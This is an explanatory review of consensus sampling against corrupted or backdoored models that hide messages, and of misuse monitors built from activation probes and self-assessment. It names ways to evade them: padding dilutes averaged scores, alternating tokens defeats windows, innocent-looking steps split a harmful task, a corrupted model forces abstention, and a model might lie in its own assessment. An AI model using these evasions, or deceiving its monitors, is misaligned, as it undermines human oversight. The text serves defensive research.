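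The last two rows show that a system can stay within the risk bound and still be useless. With s = 1, the corrupted model can veto every harmless response by giving it a probability of 0, so only the unsafe response gets through.

### Different tolerances for unsafe responses and forced abstention

The risk bound is useful only if at least s models are safe, so an adversary must corrupt k − s + 1 models to defeat it. If that many models give the same unsafe response a probability of 1, at least one of the s lowest probabilities must be 1. Each round then releases that response with probability at least 1/s.

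Forcing abstention takes s corrupted models, as long as s is less than k. They give a probability of 0 to everything the honest models might produce, so the s lowest probabilities are all 0. (If s equals k, the algorithm never abstains and simply picks a model at random.)

With five models and s = 1, an adversary must corrupt all five to defeat the risk bound but only one to force abstention. With s = 3, either attack takes three. The two numbers always sum to k + 1, the same total as for forced passes and forced blocks in a vote. Forced abstention takes the place of the forced block, so the trade-off remains. The system can withstand both attacks by the same number of corrupted models only if a majority of the models are safe.

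Even with a safe majority, the algorithm may abstain often if the safe models rarely agree. Suppose k − s models are corrupted. Take the group of k − s + 1 safe models with the greatest overlap, and call that overlap D. The chance of abstention is at most

(1 − D/s)^R.

The proof is a counting argument. At most k − s models can give a response a probability above the s-th lowest, so any group of k − s + 1 models includes at least one that gives it the s-th lowest probability or less. The lowest probability in the group is therefore no higher than the s-th lowest overall. Summing over all responses shows that Z is at least D/s.

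With three models, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, the probability of abstention is at most 0.9^R, which falls below 5% after 29 rounds. The basic theorem would then allow a risk 29 times the safe models' average, but the exact formula limits it to ten times the average for any number of rounds, because Z is at least 0.1.

### Tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random strings of 64 bits. One safe source made every string equally likely, and the other made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52. The corrupted source fixed between 1 and 16 of the bits to spell out a secret message. They ran 20,000 trials for each setting.

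As the theory predicts, the algorithm suppressed long messages much more than short ones. By the formulas above, five rounds should release an 8-bit message about 0.8% of the time and abstain about 6% of the time, while choosing a source at random would release it about 34% of the time. The algorithm should release a one-bit message about 70% of the time, slightly more often than the 67% for a random choice. The safe sources produce a given bit half the time by chance, so agreement between sources does not show that anything is wrong.

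The second test used Janus-Pro-7B, an open-weight model that generates images as tokens. Two sources sampled ordinary images from the model, and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images. Kalai and colleagues then ran consensus sampling on 30 prompts with s = 2.

| Method | Abstention | Images with the hidden number |
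|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% | 33% |
| R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

This was an easy test, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The corrupted source gave its own image a probability of 1, while the ordinary sources gave that image a probability near 0. The two ordinary sources were the same model with the same prompt, so they overlapped perfectly. In theory, the algorithm should have abstained 50% of the time in the first row with R = 1 and about 6% of the time with R = 4. The results are consistent with those rates, given how few prompts were tested. The test confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but it provides no evidence about models that differ from each other.

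### Low overlap between honest models

Sampling only where models agree comes from work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split a training set in two and train a model on each half. If a copyrighted text is in only one half, the other model would reproduce it only by accident. One of their algorithms gives each output a probability proportional to the lower of the probabilities the two models assign it, which is similar to consensus sampling with s = 1.

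Their measurements imply an overlap of at most about 85% on a typical token for two models with 350 million parameters each, trained in the same way on different parts of one data set. If the overlaps multiplied, a response of 100 tokens would have an overlap of about one in ten million. The true figure is probably higher because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, any good model is likely to continue a style that the response has already adopted, such as a style of punctuation. They still regard low overlap as a central limitation.

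In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on fine-tuned language models. They trained several copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same language task, along with either harmful or sound medical advice for each copy, and combined the copies in panels of four. They gave each panel 80 medical requests, allowing up to 20 rounds.

With s = 1, any single model could block an answer. The panels with one, two and three harmful models answered only 2, 1 and 1 of the requests, respectively, and none of the answers was harmful. The harmful models evidently blocked answers even though no one had designed them to. With s = 3, the panel with one harmful model answered 78 requests, and one answer was harmful. This high answer rate is probably optimistic, because the three sound models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds.

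Even a trivial difference can prevent agreement. In another test, Narang and colleagues trained one model to begin every response with "Eagle:" and another to begin with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests.

Narang and colleagues propose checking for agreement at every token instead. One of their rules takes the lowest probability that any model gives to each possible next token, rescales these values and samples from them. Another keeps only the changes from the original model that all the fine-tuned models share. With the second rule, the panels answered every medical request, and 3 or 4 of each panel's 80 answers were harmful. But neither rule has consensus sampling's risk bound. Rescaling can raise the probability of an unsafe token, as it did for the median, and these increases can multiply over a long response.

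Overlap is less of a problem for short answers. On a yes-or-no question, two models overlap exactly as much as they agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a simpler form of abstention, in which four models from different families answer a question and the system responds only if all four agree. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, the panel answered 85% of the questions and was right on 99.5% of those. On the difficult science questions in GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time, because the models shared errors.

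An operator therefore needs models that give the same harmless responses but don't fail in the same way. Training models differently makes shared failures less likely, but it reduces overlap. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write every response, using short hints from several larger models. The responses would then have a similar style whichever large model supplied the hint. They also suggest multiplying the release ratio by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1, which makes abstention rarer but raises the risk bound by a factor of 2^L. They tested neither suggestion.

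### Repeated calls and common harms

The risk bound applies to one call at a time. Kalai and colleagues also bound how much secret information a corrupted model can pass on in one call. They show that the algorithm is equivalent to drawing R responses from the safe models and letting the corrupted models influence only which one to release, or whether to release none. With R + 1 options, the corrupted models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits per call.

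With R = 4, the limit is about 2.3 bits per call. The card number in the image test takes 67 bits, so the corrupted model would need at least 29 calls to pass it on. This limit is reassuring for a single image, but much less so for an assistant that answers thousands of prompts.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that this problem can be severe for the similar guarantee used in copyright protection. A model can satisfy that guarantee on every prompt, even with an arbitrarily small allowance for leakage, and still let a user recover its entire training set. A smaller allowance only increases the number of prompts the user needs.

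The bound is weak for common harms even in a single call, because it multiplies the safe models' own risk. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Adam Kalai (2025) gave the example of a jailbreak that works on today's models about 5% of the time. Multiplying this by ten gives 50%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The method is better suited to hidden messages and planted flaws, which a safe model should almost never produce by accident.

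A jailbreak that works on many models is even worse, because the algorithm needs s models that are safe on the particular prompt, and one such jailbreak can make all of them unsafe at once, just as a shared weakness can make a whole panel of judges fail together. The models would then produce the same harmful response, and the algorithm would release it.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), published in December 2025, proposes a version that never abstains, called Reliable Consensus Sampling. The first R rounds are the same as before. If they all fail, the algorithm enters a *trace phase* and chooses one of the responses it has already rejected:

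1. It keeps the s rejected responses with the highest release ratios, or all of them if R is smaller than s.
2. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that any models gave it.
3. It releases the response with the highest sum.

The risk is now at most R times the safe models' average risk, plus

(1 − Z)^R × (the chance that the trace phase picks an unsafe response).

This extra term, (1 − Z)^R, is exactly the original algorithm's abstention rate, so it is negligible only when there was little abstention to remove. The paper assumes a safe majority and treats the term as negligible because Z is above zero and R can be large, but Z can be above zero and still be tiny.

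The earlier example with three models shows how much this matters when s = 2 and R = 5. If the safe models are identical and spread their harmless responses over many different wordings, Reliable Consensus Sampling always answers, and its risk is about 3.3%, compared with 1.9% for the original algorithm. If the safe models instead never give the same harmless response, rejected harmless responses have a release ratio of 0, while the unsafe response has a ratio of 3% and a probability of 1 under the corrupted model. The trace phase then picks the unsafe response if it came up in any round, so the total risk is about 87%. In that case, the risk is 4.9% for the original algorithm, which abstains 95% of the time, and 34% for choosing a model at random.

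No other fallback could fully avoid this problem. Kalai and colleagues prove that their algorithm makes the best possible trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk. A rule that never abstains can't guarantee a risk below 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models, and 1/Z is very large when the models overlap little.

The experimental results in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* look more favourable. The experiments used probabilities from three real models to represent the safe models, and altered versions of those probabilities to represent the unsafe ones. They recorded which kind of model produced each response, not whether the response was harmful.

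| Setting | Original: safe model | Original: unsafe model | Original: abstained | Reliable: safe model | Reliable: unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half of the models unsafe | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The paper reports that the new algorithm is about five times as safe, but this counts every abstention as a failure. Under the new algorithm, responses from unsafe models roughly doubled as a share of all requests, from an average of 11.7% to 22.6%, but fell as a share of released responses. The fall was largest under collusion, where the original algorithm released almost nothing from safe models. Which comparison matters more depends on whether a missing answer or a harmful one is worse. The original algorithm abstained on 72% to 83% of requests,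 so the extra term in the risk bound was far from negligible in these tests.

Another version of the algorithm uses feedback. When someone later finds that a response was unsafe, the algorithm excludes from similar tasks whichever model gave that response the highest probability. In the simulations, it identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. But this requires someone to recognize the unsafe response, so it can't help with the undetectable harms that consensus sampling was designed to address.

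## Misuse monitors that combine many scores from one conversation

A misuse monitor often uses many scores from one conversation, whereas consensus sampling compares several models' probabilities for one response. The monitor may score every token, every message or every *chunk*, a stretch of text that makes up one request, action or explanation. An aggregation rule then determines from these scores whether to raise an alert.

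Many of these monitors are *activation probes*, small classifiers that read the activations a language model already computes as it processes text. A probe can therefore score every token with almost no extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probes use about a millionth of the compute needed to run a separate language model as the monitor.

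The judges on a panel all score the same item, so a judge whose score is far from the rest has probably made a mistake. Each token is a different piece of text, however, so a few may score far above the rest because they are the harmful part. A rule with a high breakdown point is designed to ignore those few high scores.

### A short harmful passage in a long conversation

Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens. A harmful passage of 50 consecutive tokens scores 0.95 per token, everything else scores 0.02, and the monitor raises an alert at 0.5. The table compares six rules on this conversation, on one with the same passage among 100,000 tokens, and on a harmless one in which a single token scores 0.95 by mistake. The weighted average gives each token a weight of e^(5 × score), so high scores count for more. The window rule averages the scores in every run of 50 consecutive tokens and takes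 the highest average.

| Rule | 50 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 50 harmful tokens in 100,000 | One false spike in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean of the top tenth | 0.485 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50-token window | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.039 |

The median has the highest breakdown point of these rules but is the least useful. Up to 499 of the 1,000 tokens could score 0.95 and the median would still be 0.02. A trimmed mean that discards the 50 highest and 50 lowest scores would discard every score from the harmful passage.

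An attacker can exploit this without corrupting a single score, because harmless padding is correctly scored low. Lowering the alert threshold helps only up to a certain conversation length. At a threshold of 0.05, the mean catches the 50 harmful tokens among 1,000 but misses them once the conversation is longer than 1,550 tokens. Padding adds scores without replacing any, so it weakens any rule that depends on the share of high scores. It can't lower the maximum, or the highest window average if the harmful passage stays in one piece. This assumes that the harmful tokens keep their scores, but padding placed before a request could change them, because a token's activations depend on the text before it.

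A monitor that uses the maximum score has the opposite weakness, since one false spike triggers it. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of spiking, independently of the others, the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless conversations with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

A window is a compromise between the two. In the example, 26 of the 50 tokens in a window have to spike before the average reaches 0.5, so a harmful phrase of ten tokens, which averages only 0.21 over the window, is missed. A ten-token window needs only six spikes, so it can catch shorter passages, but false alarms are more likely. Harmless tokens can also dilute the average within a window. If they alternate with harmful ones, no 50-token window averages more than 0.485.

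Some monitors replace the window with an *exponential moving average*, which is easier to compute while a model is writing:

new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × previous average.

The monitor has to store only the current average, and it raises an alert if that average crosses the threshold. With α = 0.5, a single spike lifts the average from 0.02 to 0.485, and a second spike immediately after lifts it to 0.72. At that setting, the rule is not much less sensitive to spikes than the maximum.

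### Google DeepMind's test on very long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations, using only short prompts and multi-turn conversations. For the long-context test, they placed harmful requests before, after or within large amounts of ordinary code. The matching harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

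The "harmless security chats" in the table below are conversations written to resemble gradual attacks, but they never turn malicious. The last row is for a language model that reads the text and gives a verdict.

| Rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
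| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The first two rows use the same kind of probe, trained in the same way, and differ mainly in how they combine its scores. The same is true of the next two rows, where the *attention-weighted average* learns from the activations how much weight to give each token. (The maximum is a sum of several maxima, one for each set of weights that the probe learned.) In both pairs, the average works on short prompts but misses nearly all the long attacks. A rule based on peaks catches nearly all of those attacks but produces many more false alarms.

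The false alarms are partly due to calibration. Kramár and colleagues chose each rule's threshold using short prompts, and the highest of 900,000 scores is likely to exceed the highest of a few hundred even when every token is harmless. A threshold chosen using long prompts would presumably flag fewer harmless long prompts but miss some attacks.

The window rule did far better than either extreme on the long prompts but missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues selected this probe for further tests. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window rather than a plain one. The rules that caught nearly all of the multi-turn attacks also flagged most of the harmless security chats. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 60 of these chats, so the last column is rough.

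Training on long prompts is another remedy. An attention-weighted probe whose training data also included long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, slightly better than the window rule. However, that training cost 22 times as much.

### When the average does better

McKenzie and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their probes use the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect "high-stakes" interactions, where the model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other data sets. The attention-weighted average, the plain mean, and an average weighted by the scores themselves did best. The maximum and a 40-token window came close only on one medical data set, and the last token's score alone did consistently badly.

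This is probably because the two studies looked for different things. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole situation, and McKenzie and colleagues found that the evidence for it was spread across the text. A request for attack code inside a large code base is confined to a few lines. An operator therefore has to know how evidence of the harm is distributed before choosing a rule, and a monitor that covers several kinds of harm may need more than one rule.

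The best probe in this study caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to block users by itself.

### Smoothing scores and resetting the maximum

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic built to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training, the probe averages scores over a 16-token window so that a single token with a misleadingly high score can't flag a whole exchange. In use, it replaces the window with a moving average and flags the exchange if that average ever crosses the threshold.

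The training data label only whole exchanges, although a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the positions with the highest smoothed scores. A low score for an innocent opening then adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. These exchanges had at most 20,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show how the probe would perform on the prompts in the Gemini test.

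A maximum over a whole conversation also can't fall, so if a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, the maximum stays high for the rest of the conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* by labelling each chunk separately. They label a refusal as harmless even when it follows a harmful request, and their probe learns to lower its score when the danger has passed.

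Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads the activations of Beam, a model made by Reflection AI. It keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each token's score reflects earlier messages. The evaluation scores each chunk by its highest token score. On this measure, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%.

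Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. That rate is high for a system that blocks users, though ordinary traffic should trigger fewer alarms. The 93.1% is a share of chunks, while the 5% is a share of whole conversations, each containing many chunks that could set off an alarm.

### Harm that no single message reveals

An average, maximum or window can't exceed the highest score it receives. If an attacker splits a harmful task into ten steps that each look innocent and score 0.1, all the rules in the first table return 0.1.

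A monitor that added up the scores instead would eventually raise an alert, but it would also raise one for any long harmless conversation. In the first example, the scores for the 1,000 tokens that include the harmful passage add up to 66.5. A harmless conversation reaches the same total after 3,325 tokens.

The scores therefore have to take account of earlier messages, as they do in Alfano and colleagues' probe. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes a baseline monitor that reads one assistant message at a time, and sequential monitors that read the whole transcript so far and judge the assistant's latest action in that context. A sequential monitor can give the tenth step a high score because of the nine before it. But it has to read more text each time, and the harmless parts of a long transcript may still distract it.

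### Layers that escalate

Operators often put a monitor that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Anthropic's live traffic in December 2025, a probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The final score weighted the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The system refused 0.05% of requests, fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe escalated.

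Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first layer can raise many more false alarms because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal. But the second layer can't correct the first layer's misses, because those exchanges never reach it. The first threshold therefore has to be low.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe score. Their system passes prompts below the lower threshold, blocks those above the higher one, and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was wide.

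McKenzie and colleagues instead escalate the conversations whose scores are closest to the median, and average the two monitors' scores. This suits their test data because half the conversations are high-stakes, so the median falls near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. In ordinary traffic, where misuse is rare, the median conversation is almost certainly harmless, and the same rule would use the more compute-intensive monitor on easy cases.

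### Self-assessment as an extra layer

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described a layer in which Anthropic's Claude models review their own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and why it reached this assessment. The model still has its computations for the conversation in memory, so it doesn't need to read the text again.

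At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both miss.

The effect of adding such a layer depends on how the operator combines it with the existing ones and whether the layers fail on the same conversations. Suppose an existing monitor misses 20% of harmful conversations and flags 0.5% of harmless ones, while the new layer misses 22% and flags 1%. The new layer's rates are those in Anthropic's report, assuming the stronger classifier is always right.

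| Alert when | Overlap between the layers' errors | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either layer flags | None beyond chance | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Either layer flags | As much as possible | 20% | 1% |
| Both layers flag | None beyond chance | 37.6% | 0.005% |
| Both layers flag | As much as possible | 22% | 0.5% |

If the two flags catch exactly the same misuse, an operator who acts on either one gets twice as many false alarms and catches nothing new. Zhang and colleagues found that the flags don't overlap completely. Since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

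A 1% false-positive rate is still too high to act on every flag. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a million conversations produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of the flags are correct. Reviewers can use the priority score to decide which flagged conversations to read first.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Anthropic groups the flags by organization every day and sends accounts with several high-risk flags to its safety team, but doesn't use self-assessment to block responses as they happen. In a test of live blocking described in the report, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%.

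Grouping by account is another way to aggregate scores, and it can also cause dilution. At a 1% false-positive rate, an account with 100 harmless conversations a day would get five or more false flags on only about 0.3% of days, if the errors are independent. An account with ten harmful conversations among its 100 would get at least five flags about 99% of the time. But a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags, so a fixed limit of five flags a day would flag every large customer. A limit based on the share of flagged conversations would avoid this, but ten harmful conversations could then go unnoticed in the large company's traffic.

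### Whether a model shares its own failure

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a separate moderation model is at least isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate. In self-assessment, the model that read that prompt also has to recognize that it should have refused. If the attacker has convinced the model that a request is legitimate research, the model may repeat that judgment in its assessment.

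The overall rate of 78% could hide this problem, because harmful requests that Claude refused are probably easier for it to flag. Suppose Claude refused 60% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and self-assessment caught 95% of those. It would then have caught only about half of the conversations in which Claude complied, which are the ones where an extra layer matters most. The real split may be quite different.

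Some evidence suggests that monitors don't necessarily fail together just because they use the same model. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe, which reads the protected model's own activations, with two separate classifiers. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers. Self-assessment may not be as independent as a probe, because it relies on the model's own judgment, while a probe is a separately trained classifier.

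Training can introduce shared errors too. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned to write its assessments from examples produced by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have inherited that model's blind spots. It adds that a model capable of deceiving users in its answers could also lie in its assessments. In Anthropic's tests of four models, the share of violations caught rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Those tests covered misuse by users, so they don't show how reliable the assessments would be if a model had a reason to hide its own behaviour.
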